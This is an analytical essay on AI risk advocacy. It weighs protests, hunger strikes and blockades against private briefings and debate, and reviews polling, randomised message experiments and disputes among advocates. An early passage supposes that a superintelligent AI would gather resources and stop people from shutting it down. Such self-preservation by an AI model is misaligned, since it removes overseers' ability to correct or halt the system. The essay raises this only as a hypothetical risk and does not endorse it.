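# Pressure and discussion in AI risk advocacy: what evidence shows about which tactics work

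## The two approaches and how their success can be measured

AI risk advocates think that advanced artificial intelligence could do irreversible harm, and they want others to help prevent it. Some march, hold hunger strikes outside company offices, block doorways and demand an immediate halt. Others brief lawmakers in private, debate opponents and talk with researchers one at a time. The two camps often agree about the danger but disagree about whether, if disaster may be near, it is better to force action now or to convince people by argument and let action follow.

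Pressure tactics are public acts meant to force a response, such as protests, hunger strikes, blockades and demands for an immediate halt. Discussion is a two-way exchange in which the listener can question and object, as in an interview, a briefing, a debate or a deliberative meeting. The same person may turn from one to the other. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon (2026) explained why someone who had tried for years to engage the AI company Anthropic on the merits of its plans would now protest outside its offices. Raemon still granted that Anthropic's strategy might conceivably work.

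Advocates of both approaches fear existential risk, the risk that humans will go extinct or permanently lose control over the future. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers do not yet know how to ensure that such a system would pursue what its makers want. Whatever its goals, it would probably find it useful to gather resources and stop people from shutting it down, a tendency called instrumental convergence. If it were more capable than its overseers, it might succeed. Many advocates worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, because each round could leave people less time to notice a mistake.

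Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds above 10% within the next decade and added that the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. These are personal judgements about an unprecedented event, and Axios pointed out that "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty when people inside a lab use it.

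Advocates take this case to the public, AI researchers and lawmakers. A tactic that works on one group may not work on another, because advocates need different things from each and the groups differ in how much they already know. Members of the public can vote, sign petitions and march. Researchers can argue with their employers, refuse work or resign, and lawmakers can pass laws. A researcher at an AI company has probably met the arguments before, but *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that some 80% to 85% of the British parliamentarians García Martínez briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI of any kind.

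Before 2023 advocates worked mostly out of public view, in AI companies, governments and think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* and other sources call this approach the "inside game". In March 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, the group Stop AI was founded in 2024, three of its protesters were arrested at OpenAI's doors in February 2025, and hunger strikes took place outside AI companies in September 2025. Hundreds marched on AI offices in San Francisco in July 2026 (Hunter 2026, *Photos*), and a nationwide protest followed in October (KQED 2026, *Freeze AI Now*). On 19 November police arrested protesters at Anthropic's headquarters (Pho 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*), and on 21 November the group PauseAI held a rally. Daily updates from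 a new hunger strike at Anthropic began on 23 November (Davis 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). On 5 December another march went through central London (Mills 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

### Content, format and request

People who argue about tactics tend to treat a campaign's predictions, demands and tactics as a single package. For example, *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that if anyone builds superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth will most likely die. It then cites the 2023 letter's call for an immediate pause and lists pickets, slow marches, roadblocks and office occupations.

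The post conflates three choices that a campaigner can make separately: content, format and request. Yudkowsky's prediction is content, which can be stark or mild. Stark content states the worst outcome, usually extinction, without softening it. The marches and roadblocks are a mostly one-way format, because passers-by see the placards but have little chance to argue back. The pause is a request to act at once. A campaigner could instead ask people only to consider the matter further, by reading something, holding a hearing or coming to a second meeting.

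García Martínez's briefings for the non-profit ControlAI show that a private discussion can carry a stark message. In meetings of about 45 minutes, parliamentarians discussed extinction and welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions". Andrea Miotti writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the group tells lawmakers what is at stake "without mincing words". The London march of 5 December was a public protest with a milder message. On its sign-up page, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug called only for "greater democratic oversight and regulation" and complained about misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres, without mentioning extinction. The group also scheduled a people's assembly for four o'clock that afternoon, according to its *Let People Control AI*, so that marchers could go straight from a one-way format to a two-way one.

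Most comparisons of tactics change several things at once. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares PauseAI's London protest of February 2026, which drew about 300 people, with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania against a data centre, which gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The essay treats the gap as a sign that extinction mobilises people less than local harms do. That may be true, and the essay has better evidence for it elsewhere, but the campaigns differed in more than their content. Signing a petition takes far less time than attending a protest, and the petitioners wanted a town to refuse one building, while the protesters wanted an entire industry to change course. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap was due to the focus on extinction.

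Demands vary a good deal even among hunger strikers. In November 2026 Elliot Callender, the hunger striker outside Anthropic, listed eight conditions, any one of which would end the fast. They range from a warning on every product, headed "AI might kill everyone", to a ratified treaty that halts AI research (TechSpot, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*, 2026). Michaël Trazzi, who had fasted outside Google DeepMind in London a year earlier, told Dazed about looking for something that the company's chief, Demis Hassabis, "might actually do" within weeks. Anyone counting successful hunger strikes has to decide whether a warning label and a treaty count the same.

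It can also be hard to establish what a protest asked for, because reports of it can differ. Mills reports that around 1,000 people attended PauseAI's November rally and demanded a formal moratorium on advanced AI. Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, apparently about the same event, describes hundreds of people calling for stricter regulation.

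In these comparisons, the speaker often differs as well as the approach. García Martínez found that simply claiming "AI poses an extinction risk" put the burden of proof on a stranger from a campaign group. Parliamentarians responded much better when shown a 2023 statement that made nearly the same claim and was signed by Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies.

### From attention to enacted policy

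A tactic can succeed in several senses, and it helps to set them out as steps.

| Step | What changes | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People notice the message | Views, press coverage, turnout |
| Belief | People think the danger more likely or more serious | Estimates of the chance of catastrophe |
| Salience | People rank the issue higher among the problems they care about | Lists of the most important issues |
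| Policy support | People agree with a measure such as regulation, a pause or a ban | Answers to polls |
| Personal action | People do something that costs them time, money or standing | Signatures, letters, donations, resignations |
| Enacted policy | A government or company adopts the measure | Laws, orders, binding commitments |

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose a message reaches a million people and one in ten moves on at each of the next four steps, so that a hundred end up acting. If a louder version reaches two million but convinces only one in twenty at the step of belief, with the other rates unchanged, a hundred people still act. So we can't tell from the number of views whether a tactic was worth using.

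A statement that attracts attention can lead people to a conclusion the speaker did not intend. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Hubinger publicly backed the post. Axios reported that many onlookers saw Hubinger's statement as a communications blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

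People can also believe in a risk without worrying much about it. *Effective AI Outreach*, another forum post, cites an early survey in which 22% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, while fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI in everyday life. At least 12% of adults therefore thought extinction was a real possibility but did not worry a lot. The figures are old, and Americans have since become more negative about AI, but the gap is easy to understand because people accept many alarming claims that they rarely think about.

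The next gap is between being convinced of the risk and acting on it. Pho (2026) observed in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that AI safety advocates describe an apocalypse yet hesitate over drastic measures. Transformer quotes Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, as explaining small turnouts by saying that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting."

The sources disagree about how much public opinion affects government policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) bases its case for engaging the public on the premise that policymakers in democracies respond to it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a well-known study of nearly 1,800 US policy questions, which found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. The essay argues that salience can change this. Lobbyists win while an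 issue is technical and gets little attention, but lose some of their advantage once it starts to decide votes. This is plausible, and it would explain why the UK's AI bill has stalled even though 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator. It remains a theory, though, and the essay itself acknowledges that enormous public pressure over gun control in the US has produced little federal law.

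Winning over lawmakers does not guarantee lasting policy either. ControlAI reports a coalition of more than 110 UK lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes an amendment on catastrophic AI risk, sponsored by 11 MPs, that the House had not yet considered when the post appeared. Governments can also reverse policies they have adopted. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was among the main results of the inside game, but the Trump administration rescinded it.

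That order also shows that the steps need not come in sequence, since officials and experts produced it without first making AI a leading concern of voters. A campaign aimed at lawmakers may skip the public, and a protest may raise an issue's salience even if most people dislike the protesters. The six steps are best treated as separate measurements, each of which a tactic might raise, lower or leave unchanged.

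### Basic terms of study design

Suppose a campaign shows people a video, and 60% of them then say they support a pause. That figure means little on its own, because nobody knows how many would have said so without the video. Researchers can estimate this with a control group of similar people who get no message or a neutral one. In a randomised experiment, people are assigned to the groups by chance, so apart from luck the groups differ only in what the researchers showed them.

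*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports an experiment of this kind from Britain. The researchers picked 100 news articles about disruptive protests and showed each one to 26 people. They compared 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read no article, and found that environmental issues were more salient among the readers. The design supports the conclusion that reading an article caused the difference. It provides weaker evidence about how protest affects a whole country, since the control group also lived in Britain and had presumably heard of the same protests.

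A before-and-after study asks the same people the same questions before and after an event, usually without a comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys from an evening at Harvard with a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk, if AI development goes on unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. According to statistical tests, a shift this large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, but these tests don't address other explanations. The arguments may have moved people, or an hour of thinking about the question may have had the same effect, whatever the speakers said. In studies of this kind, the people who liked the event least may also leave before filling in the second form.

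The Harvard audience also raises the problem of self-selection, in which people who choose to take part differ from those who don't. People who attend an evening talk on AI and extinction are not typical voters. The median audience member put the risk at 50% before the talk, well above Hinton's figure for extinction, though the two questions are not identical. Lawmakers self-select too. One in three of those who met García Martínez went on to support ControlAI's campaign publicly. That rate is high, but these lawmakers had all agreed to a meeting, and the first invitations went to parliamentarians with a known interest in AI.

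Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answers one feels are expected. A person who has spent an hour with a friendly advocate may report more agreement than they feel. García Martínez noted that parliamentarians are polite and will not tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. The remedy was to ignore compliments and count actions, such as an introduction to a colleague, an offer to sponsor an event, or a signature that the lawmaker would later have to defend. Actions are harder to fake than praise, but judging a meeting's effect still requires a comparison, since some lawmakers might have signed after reading a two-page letter.

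Hunger strikes and blockades are much harder to study than messages. Researchers can randomly choose who reads about a fast, but not which AI companies face one, and there are only a handful of those companies. If Anthropic were to change its plans this winter, it would be hard to separate the effect of Callender's fast from the effects of Coxon's resignation, a Senate proposal to ban superintelligence and the demands of new shareholders.

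## The reasoning for pressure and the reasoning for discussion

There is little direct evidence about fasts and blockades, so advocates have mostly chosen their tactics by argument, largely in forum posts addressed to each other. Some of the sharpest disagreements are between people on the same side.

### The case for pressure

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US made one of the fullest cases for pressure in 2023. Its core is roughly this:

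1. AI may cause human extinction, and there may be only a few years left in which to prevent it.
2. AI companies won't slow down enough of their own accord, and advocates can't match their money and access by argument alone.
3. Politicians respond to voters, and most voters already want AI development to slow.
4. Nearly all safety advocates work quietly from the inside, so one more person achieves more by campaigning in public.
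5. Therefore more advocates should publicly demand a halt.

The halt Elmore wants is global, covers the most capable models, and lasts until it is safe to go on.

Elmore argues that the delays critics usually count against regulation become a benefit if time is short. Elmore points out that US federal bodies take 3.4 years on average to complete the environmental assessments that the law requires before certain projects. If catastrophe might be five years away, a rule that held up AI development for three years would be valuable even if officials drafted it clumsily. Some people find "pause AI" too vague to enact. Elmore replies that legislators write the details of laws anyway, and that campaigners need a message that is harder to misread than "regulate AI".

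The post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* disputes this. It argues that governments may regulate AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, and that the resulting laws could make it harder to pass laws aimed at extinction risk. Talk of a dangerous technology may also tempt governments to race to develop it. Elmore's argument depends on most slowdowns being better than none, which is false if passing a weak law makes legislators less willing to pass a stronger one.

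Figures support the premise about lobbying. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, reports that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry (including ten with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics. Transformer reported that Leading the Future, a network of industry-backed political funds in the US, launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour its agenda and oppose those who don't.

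These figures show that companies have far more access and money, but pressure is only one possible remedy. CeSIA's head wants advocates to talk to officials much more, and to the same officials repeatedly, because people seldom change their minds after one conversation. Another 72 meetings would have brought civil society level with industry, and ControlAI alone has briefed about that many British lawmakers. The money is harder to match, and Elmore expects voters to make up the difference. A poll in August 2023 found that 58% of Americans favoured a six-month pause, but few of them were likely to base their vote on it. In July 2026, CeSIA's head judged that AI still barely appeared in most polls about voters' priorities, although it was climbing fast.

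Some advocates also feel a duty to speak out. Elmore thinks it is wrong to withhold a warning from the public. Nate Soares, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urges people to state their real beliefs "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.) Soares also argues for this as a tactic, because listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief and then treat the belief as shameful.

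CeSIA's head gives an example of the silence Soares has in mind. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a call for red lines on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no specific risks because they worried that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA wavered for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own.

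The duty to be candid is a reason for advocates not to keep quiet to protect their standing, but it isn't a reason to prefer protests to briefings, since advocates can give a stark message in either. Boldness can also backfire, because an advocate who treats the danger as obvious may lose a listener who doesn't find it obvious and wanted to hear the argument.

Advocates of pressure also disagree about whom to press. Hunger strikers have targeted AI companies, but Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that stopping a single company would achieve almost nothing. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would appoint someone else, and if Google gave up AI research, its researchers would join other firms. In his view, only an international ban, enforced everywhere, would help. He uses the same reasoning against violence, since an attack on one company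 would leave the rest running and so would fail even for someone with no moral objection to it. A hunger striker could accept all this and reply that the fast is really aimed at the public. It could then succeed even if the company ignored it, depending on how the public reacted.

### The case for discussion

The case for discussion is more scattered. Put together from several authors, it runs:

1. A fairly small number of well-informed people decide how companies and governments handle AI risk.
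2. These people respond to accurate, specific arguments and stop trusting those who exaggerate.
3. Advocates make fewer mistakes when their listeners can object.
4. Pressure works about as well for false claims as for true ones, and it can turn a common danger into a partisan cause.
5. Therefore advocates should rely mainly on discussion.

*An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, provides much of the support for the second and third premises. Shlegeris calls people "moderates" if they ask AI companies for relatively cheap safety measures, and "radicals" if they seek costly restrictions on the whole field. Shlegeris argues that moderates spend their days with company staff who know the subject and will "judge [them] harshly" for a flimsy argument. Moderates can add caveats without weakening their case, and they often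 learn from the staff. They also make specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them. Radicals mostly address people who know little about AI and whose attention they first have to win, so they face less pressure to get the details right.

Shlegeris doesn't consider this a strong reason to think that moderates have the better strategy, and is enthusiastic about many radical projects. Shlegeris also admits that the post conflates making moderate demands with talking to company staff. One can happen without the other, as in ControlAI's briefings. Much of the benefit that Shlegeris describes seems to come from talking to informed listeners, and radicals could get it too by seeking out such listeners, if those listeners agreed to talk.

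In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky replied that moderates' beliefs are distorted too, because their social circle rewards beliefs that sound reasonable. He gave two examples from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work: a forecast that gave 2050 as the median date for human-level AI and a report that put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Another commenter answered that moderate strategies don't require moderate beliefs. Someone who thinks extinction is likely may still ask for cheap precautions because companies might agree to them.

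Yudkowsky had also misstated one of the report's estimates, and he accepted the correction when other readers quoted the original. This is a small example of what Shlegeris means, since nobody at a rally could have checked the figure. It doesn't answer the larger complaint, though, because company staff who are well placed to catch a technical error may still be poor judges of whether their employer should stop. Elmore makes the related point that advocates who depend on the industry for a salary or for access to its models can be wrong in ways that nobody around them has a reason to point out.

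Informed listeners have not always acted on good arguments, either. CeSIA's head quotes Shlegeris as saying that there is now a list of about 40 measures that would probably remove much of the danger, and that none of them seems very hard. Shlegeris had meanwhile become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite to adopt. This is a problem for the case for discussion, because it suggests that companies lack the will to act more than they lack arguments.

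The fourth premise draws on a distinction that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander made in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 Slate Star Codex post about American politics. Alexander calls violence, rhetoric and moving documentaries symmetric weapons because they work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. Tobacco companies, for example, can also hire good film-makers. He calls logical debate asymmetric because, under good conditions, the side with the truth can produce better evidence. Those conditions are demanding, since both people must want to be there, respect each other, stick to an agreed subject, and have no audience cheering them on. A televised debate about AI would not meet the last condition.

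A hunger strike is largely symmetric by this test. It is good evidence that the striker is sincere, but people have also starved themselves for mistaken causes. Alexander still thinks people should use symmetric weapons, because their opponents will, but shouldn't mistake them for a long-term solution. Alexander also concedes that debate is extremely slow, works only on people willing to talk in good faith, and reaches few of them per hour of effort, but hopes that small gains will accumulate over many years. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years could accept this reasoning and still choose to march.

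Some critics also worry about whom a mass movement would attract. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026) argues that stories of conflict between enemies attract attention, so activists who want attention tend to tell them. In the most alarming case, Moreno-Gama, who was linked to a violent attack in 2026, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Anyone can post on a public server, so the case is weak evidence about the typical recruit, but it shows how easily the public can link a group with someone the group doesn't control.

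Partisan division is the danger Elmore takes most seriously. Elmore wrote in 2023 that if Donald Trump adopted the phrase "Pause AI", his opponents might start to favour acceleration overnight. Elmore's reply is that AI will become a partisan issue whatever advocates do, and that a broad coalition is the best protection. CeSIA's head says AI has already become a partisan issue. Elmore's reply is weaker than it sounds, since a somewhat partisan issue can become much more partisan. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) recommends that advocates stop commenting on subjects like housing or campus politics, because doing so leads others to see AI risk as one more political cause. That advice applies equally to people who give private briefings and people who march.

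*Don't associate AI safety with activism* argues that the public increasingly sees activists as people who will damage art, block roads and lie for their cause. It grants that PauseAI does none of this, but says PauseAI looks like groups that do and so will soon repel more people than it attracts. The post has no data on how the public sees PauseAI. The look of a protest also matters much less if onlookers judge protesters mostly by whether they agree with the protesters' goal.

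In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) rejects much of the reasoning for both pressure and discussion. Ruthenis argues that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and works best the first time, because a failed attempt leaves the listener better informed and harder to move. In Ruthenis's view, AI researchers and US policymakers had already heard the case and made up their minds by then, so trying further to persuade them had almost no value. Ruthenis recommends informing the general public instead, but thinks small protests would come too early because many people would first encounter the idea of AI extinction through what looked like a fringe group.

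Ruthenis probably dismissed the experts too quickly. A commenter objected that AI researchers revise their views all the time as new evidence comes in. According to CeSIA's head, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by July 2026, up from a handful in early 2023. Their views changed, or at least their willingness to speak did, but we can't tell from the count whether briefings, protests or the progress of AI itself caused the change.

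### Common knowledge, radical flanks and fear

Behind these arguments are three ideas about how public acts affect people, all of which come from outside the AI debate.

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Many people may worry about AI in private yet do nothing because each assumes that the others aren't worried. A march can make their worry common knowledge because every marcher sees the others, but private briefings can't, however many are held, unless the lawmakers later speak up.

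Ruthenis describes protest as a cascade that depends on common knowledge. Some people will protest alone, others once a few have started, and others only in a crowd. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic illustration in 1978. In a group of 100 people, one will act alone, one needs to see one other person act, one needs to see two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up joining. But if the person who needed to see one other person act needs to see two instead, the protest stops at one person, although opinion in the crowd has hardly changed. A small turnout may therefore be a poor measure of how many people agree, but it may also make it common knowledge that hardly anyone came.

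In the comments on *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, Elmore and Ruthenis disagreed about small protests. Elmore said that they are the only way to get to big ones. Another commenter recalled that large protests against a US internet bill and a railway station in Stuttgart did not follow a long run of small ones. A third replied that the Stuttgart protesters could draw on decades of environmental organising. Similarly, an established movement helped Germans to protest in large numbers after the Fukushima nuclear accident, while little happened in other countries.

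At the time, PauseAI's San Francisco protests had been stuck at 25 to 40 people for many months, and the commenter who cited Stuttgart thought the movement was unlikely to start growing. That prediction looks too pessimistic, since hundreds marched in San Francisco in July 2026. It is unclear whether the earlier protests helped, because AI had also become far more capable and prominent in the news.

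The radical flank effect is the increase or decrease in support for a movement's moderate wing that its radical wing causes. Radicals can help moderates by drawing attention to the issue, making moderates look reasonable by comparison, widening the range of opinions that people find acceptable (the Overton window), and improving the moderates' bargaining position. Elmore's example is the Humane League, an animal charity that seeks welfare commitments from food companies. If a company refuses, more radical activists may break into its suppliers' farms and film the animals, so a deal with the charity looks more attractive.

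The effect can also be negative. If people see the whole movement as one group, they blame the moderates for what the radicals do. Transformer reported that Anton Leicht, a researcher who opposes building a mass movement, argued that it exposes reasonable organisations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters". Elmore answers that this risk shrinks as more people hear about AI danger and form their own opinions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that the effect can go either way and that violence in particular can taint a whole movement. Much depends on whether the audience can tell the moderates from the radicals. An official who has met a moderate group several times probably can, but a voter who sees ten seconds of a blockade on television may not be able to. Measurements from other movements, discussed later, also show both positive and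 negative effects.

Stark messages can frighten people, and Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, describes how people respond. They first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge whether the remedy would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them, and frightening them more strengthens this reaction.

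Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found that frightening messages work better with a remedy attached, but they differ on whether fear works without one. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues concluded in 2013 that threats change behaviour only when people feel able to respond. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found in 2015 that fear helped somewhat even without a remedy, and found no conditions in which it backfired. Most of these studies were about health, where people can usually carry out the remedy themselves, for example by quitting smoking, whereas no individual can stop superintelligence.

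This makes the choice of request important. "AI will kill everyone" gives listeners nothing to do, whereas "ask your MP to sign this statement" gives them a task, though they may doubt it will help. A volunteer who described handing out PauseAI's flyers wrote in the same comments that between a quarter and a half of passers-by were open to the idea of existential risk, and that the strongest objections came from people who thought social change was impossible. If that is typical, campaigners may gain more by presenting evidence that campaigns can succeed than by describing the danger in more frightening terms.

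### An illustrative calculation

To settle the dispute, we would need to know how many people each tactic reaches and what shares of them it convinces and repels. In an example with invented numbers, discussion reaches 5% of a population of 1,000,000 (50,000 people) and convinces 4% of those, which adds 2,000 supporters. Pressure reaches 20% (200,000 people), convinces 1.5% of those (3,000) and repels 0.5% (1,000), so its net gain is also 2,000.

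| Illustrative assumptions | Net gain from discussion | Net gain from pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Discussion reaches 10% | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Pressure reaches 40% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Pressure repels 1% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Pressure repels 2% | 2,000 | −1,000 |
| Decision after one year, with discussion spread evenly over five | 400 | 2,000 |

Reach matters a lot if most people have never heard the argument about AI risk. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) says this is true of policymakers as well as the public, and that think tanks wrongly act as if persuasion were the bottleneck. Alfour devised ControlAI's plan for approaching institutions directly, so here the argument for more reach supports discussion. Reach also magnifies backlash. If pressure repels a fixed share of its audience, doubling the audience doubles the number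 of people repelled.

The backlash rate will be hard to measure precisely. A rise from 0.5% to 1% halves the gain from pressure, but if opinion is about evenly split, an experiment would need roughly 160,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a shift of half a percentage point. Studies with a few thousand participants can rule out a large backlash but not one this small.

The last row assumes that pressure reaches everyone in the first year. This is why people who expect superintelligence soon tend to find pressure more attractive, even if they agree with people who favor discussion about everything else. Pressure's advantage would shrink if the supporters it won soon lost interest. If half of the 3,000 drifted away within the year while the 1,000 opponents stayed opposed, the net gain would be 500, only 100 more than from discussion.

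Comparing tactics by net support is also a choice about what to count. Suppose pressure produces 3,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents, while discussion produces 2,000 supporters and no opponents. Pressure does better on a petition, where only signatures count. In a referendum the two do equally well, because each adds a net 2,000 votes. In a legislature where a determined minority can block a bill, the 1,000 opponents may matter more than the extra supporters. And if the 2,000 supporters gained through discussion include a few ministers, comparing totals misses most of what discussion achieved.

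The two campaigns may also affect each other if they run at once. A positive radical flank effect that raised the success rate of discussion from 4% to 5% would add 500 supporters, and a negative one that lowered it to 3% would lose 500. Pressure would still be worth adding in either case, because it brings in 2,000 supporters on its own. If backlash had already cancelled that gain, pressure would be worth adding only if the flank effect were positive.

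Finally, supporters may make little difference until there are enough of them. Yudkowsky argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people at risk, since the other 95% would still build dangerous AI slightly later. Suppose a ban needs 3,000 net supporters. Discussion that reliably yields 2,000 would always fail, while pressure with equal chances of yielding nothing or 4,000 would succeed half the time, even though the average is the same. Advocates who think they are losing therefore have a reason to gamble on pressure, and those who think they are close to winning have a reason to avoid it.

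## Randomised experiments on messages to the public

The calculation above used invented rates of persuasion and backlash. Randomised experiments can supply real ones, at least for the content of a message.

### Fear and hope

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article about how powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misused it or because it got out of control. One version covered only the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read no article. Roniger then asked everyone to rate the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), and to say whether they would support a federal AI regulator and a six-month pause on some AI development.

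The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. In the control group, which read no article, 2% gave the top rating of 7, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. If the groups were about equal in size, those shares represent roughly 6 and 27 people. Readers of the frightening article were also a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating, and the article raised support for a pause more than the other two did.

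All three articles raised support for regulation, and the differences among them could be due to chance. The hopeful article had the highest average, which an automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum reported as a finding that hope creates more support for regulation. The data are compatible with that claim but don't establish it. Roniger thinks the hopeful article did well partly because its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work, which fits the theory that frightening messages need to include a remedy.

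The experiment is some evidence that stark content doesn't backfire, since even the article that offered no hope raised average support for regulation. A minority of readers may still have been put off. The result also may not apply to blockades, since being stopped on the way to work is very different from reading an article at home.

A larger problem is that each emotion had only one article. If the frightening one was also clearer or better written, that could explain its results. When a reader raised this, Roniger agreed that the articles differed in other ways and said that this was why the survey also asked people which emotions they had felt. People who felt more afraid did support a pause more, but this doesn't show that fear caused their support, because the experiment randomised only which article they read. Someone already worried about AI could have reported more fear and more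 support for a pause after reading any of the three. To isolate fear, researchers would need several frightening articles and several hopeful ones. Roniger also cautioned that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Warnings about everyday harms can raise support for regulation too. In May 2024, researchers gave 877 Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks to jobs, health care, public safety and education. Another 829 read an article of similar length on AI's benefits in the same areas, and a control group of 1,330 read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article about risks made people's expectations of AI 0.80 points more negative, while the article about benefits made them 0.40 points more positive. Reading about risks also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, equivalent to about one reader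 in five moving up one point, and reading about benefits did not lower it.

These estimates may be somewhat too high or too low because the survey ejected anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to skim, so it probably kept more of its impatient members. The length of the message may also matter. In an earlier American experiment, some people saw a single sentence warning that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who did not see it.

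Alarming articles can also change opinions that advocates didn't mean to change. In the May 2024 experiment, readers of the article about risks became more inclined to think that science replaces old problems with new ones. In a Dutch experiment with 658 people, alarmist articles about AI and disinformation lowered trust in journalism. Most tests of AI messages don't measure these effects, which matter to advocates who rely on scientists and the press to carry their warnings.

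Very little of this work concerns the international agreements that many advocates consider essential. A pair of randomised experiments, each with about 40 Americans, tested exercises meant to increase support for international cooperation on advanced AI. In the first, participants considered whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligence. In the second, they imagined being a US president who had to decide whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation, but experiments this small could have detected only a very large effect.

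### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Some critics object to extinction warnings because they think public concern is limited, so people who worry about a speculative catastrophe will worry less about biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs. They think this suits AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

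In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risk. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. They then asked participants whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

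Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 effects were zero, about three would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so they also applied a stricter test that allows for this. The table gives the difference between people who read about existential risk and the control group. An asterisk marks results that fail the stricter test, and a dash means the article gives no figure.

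| Belief about AI | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

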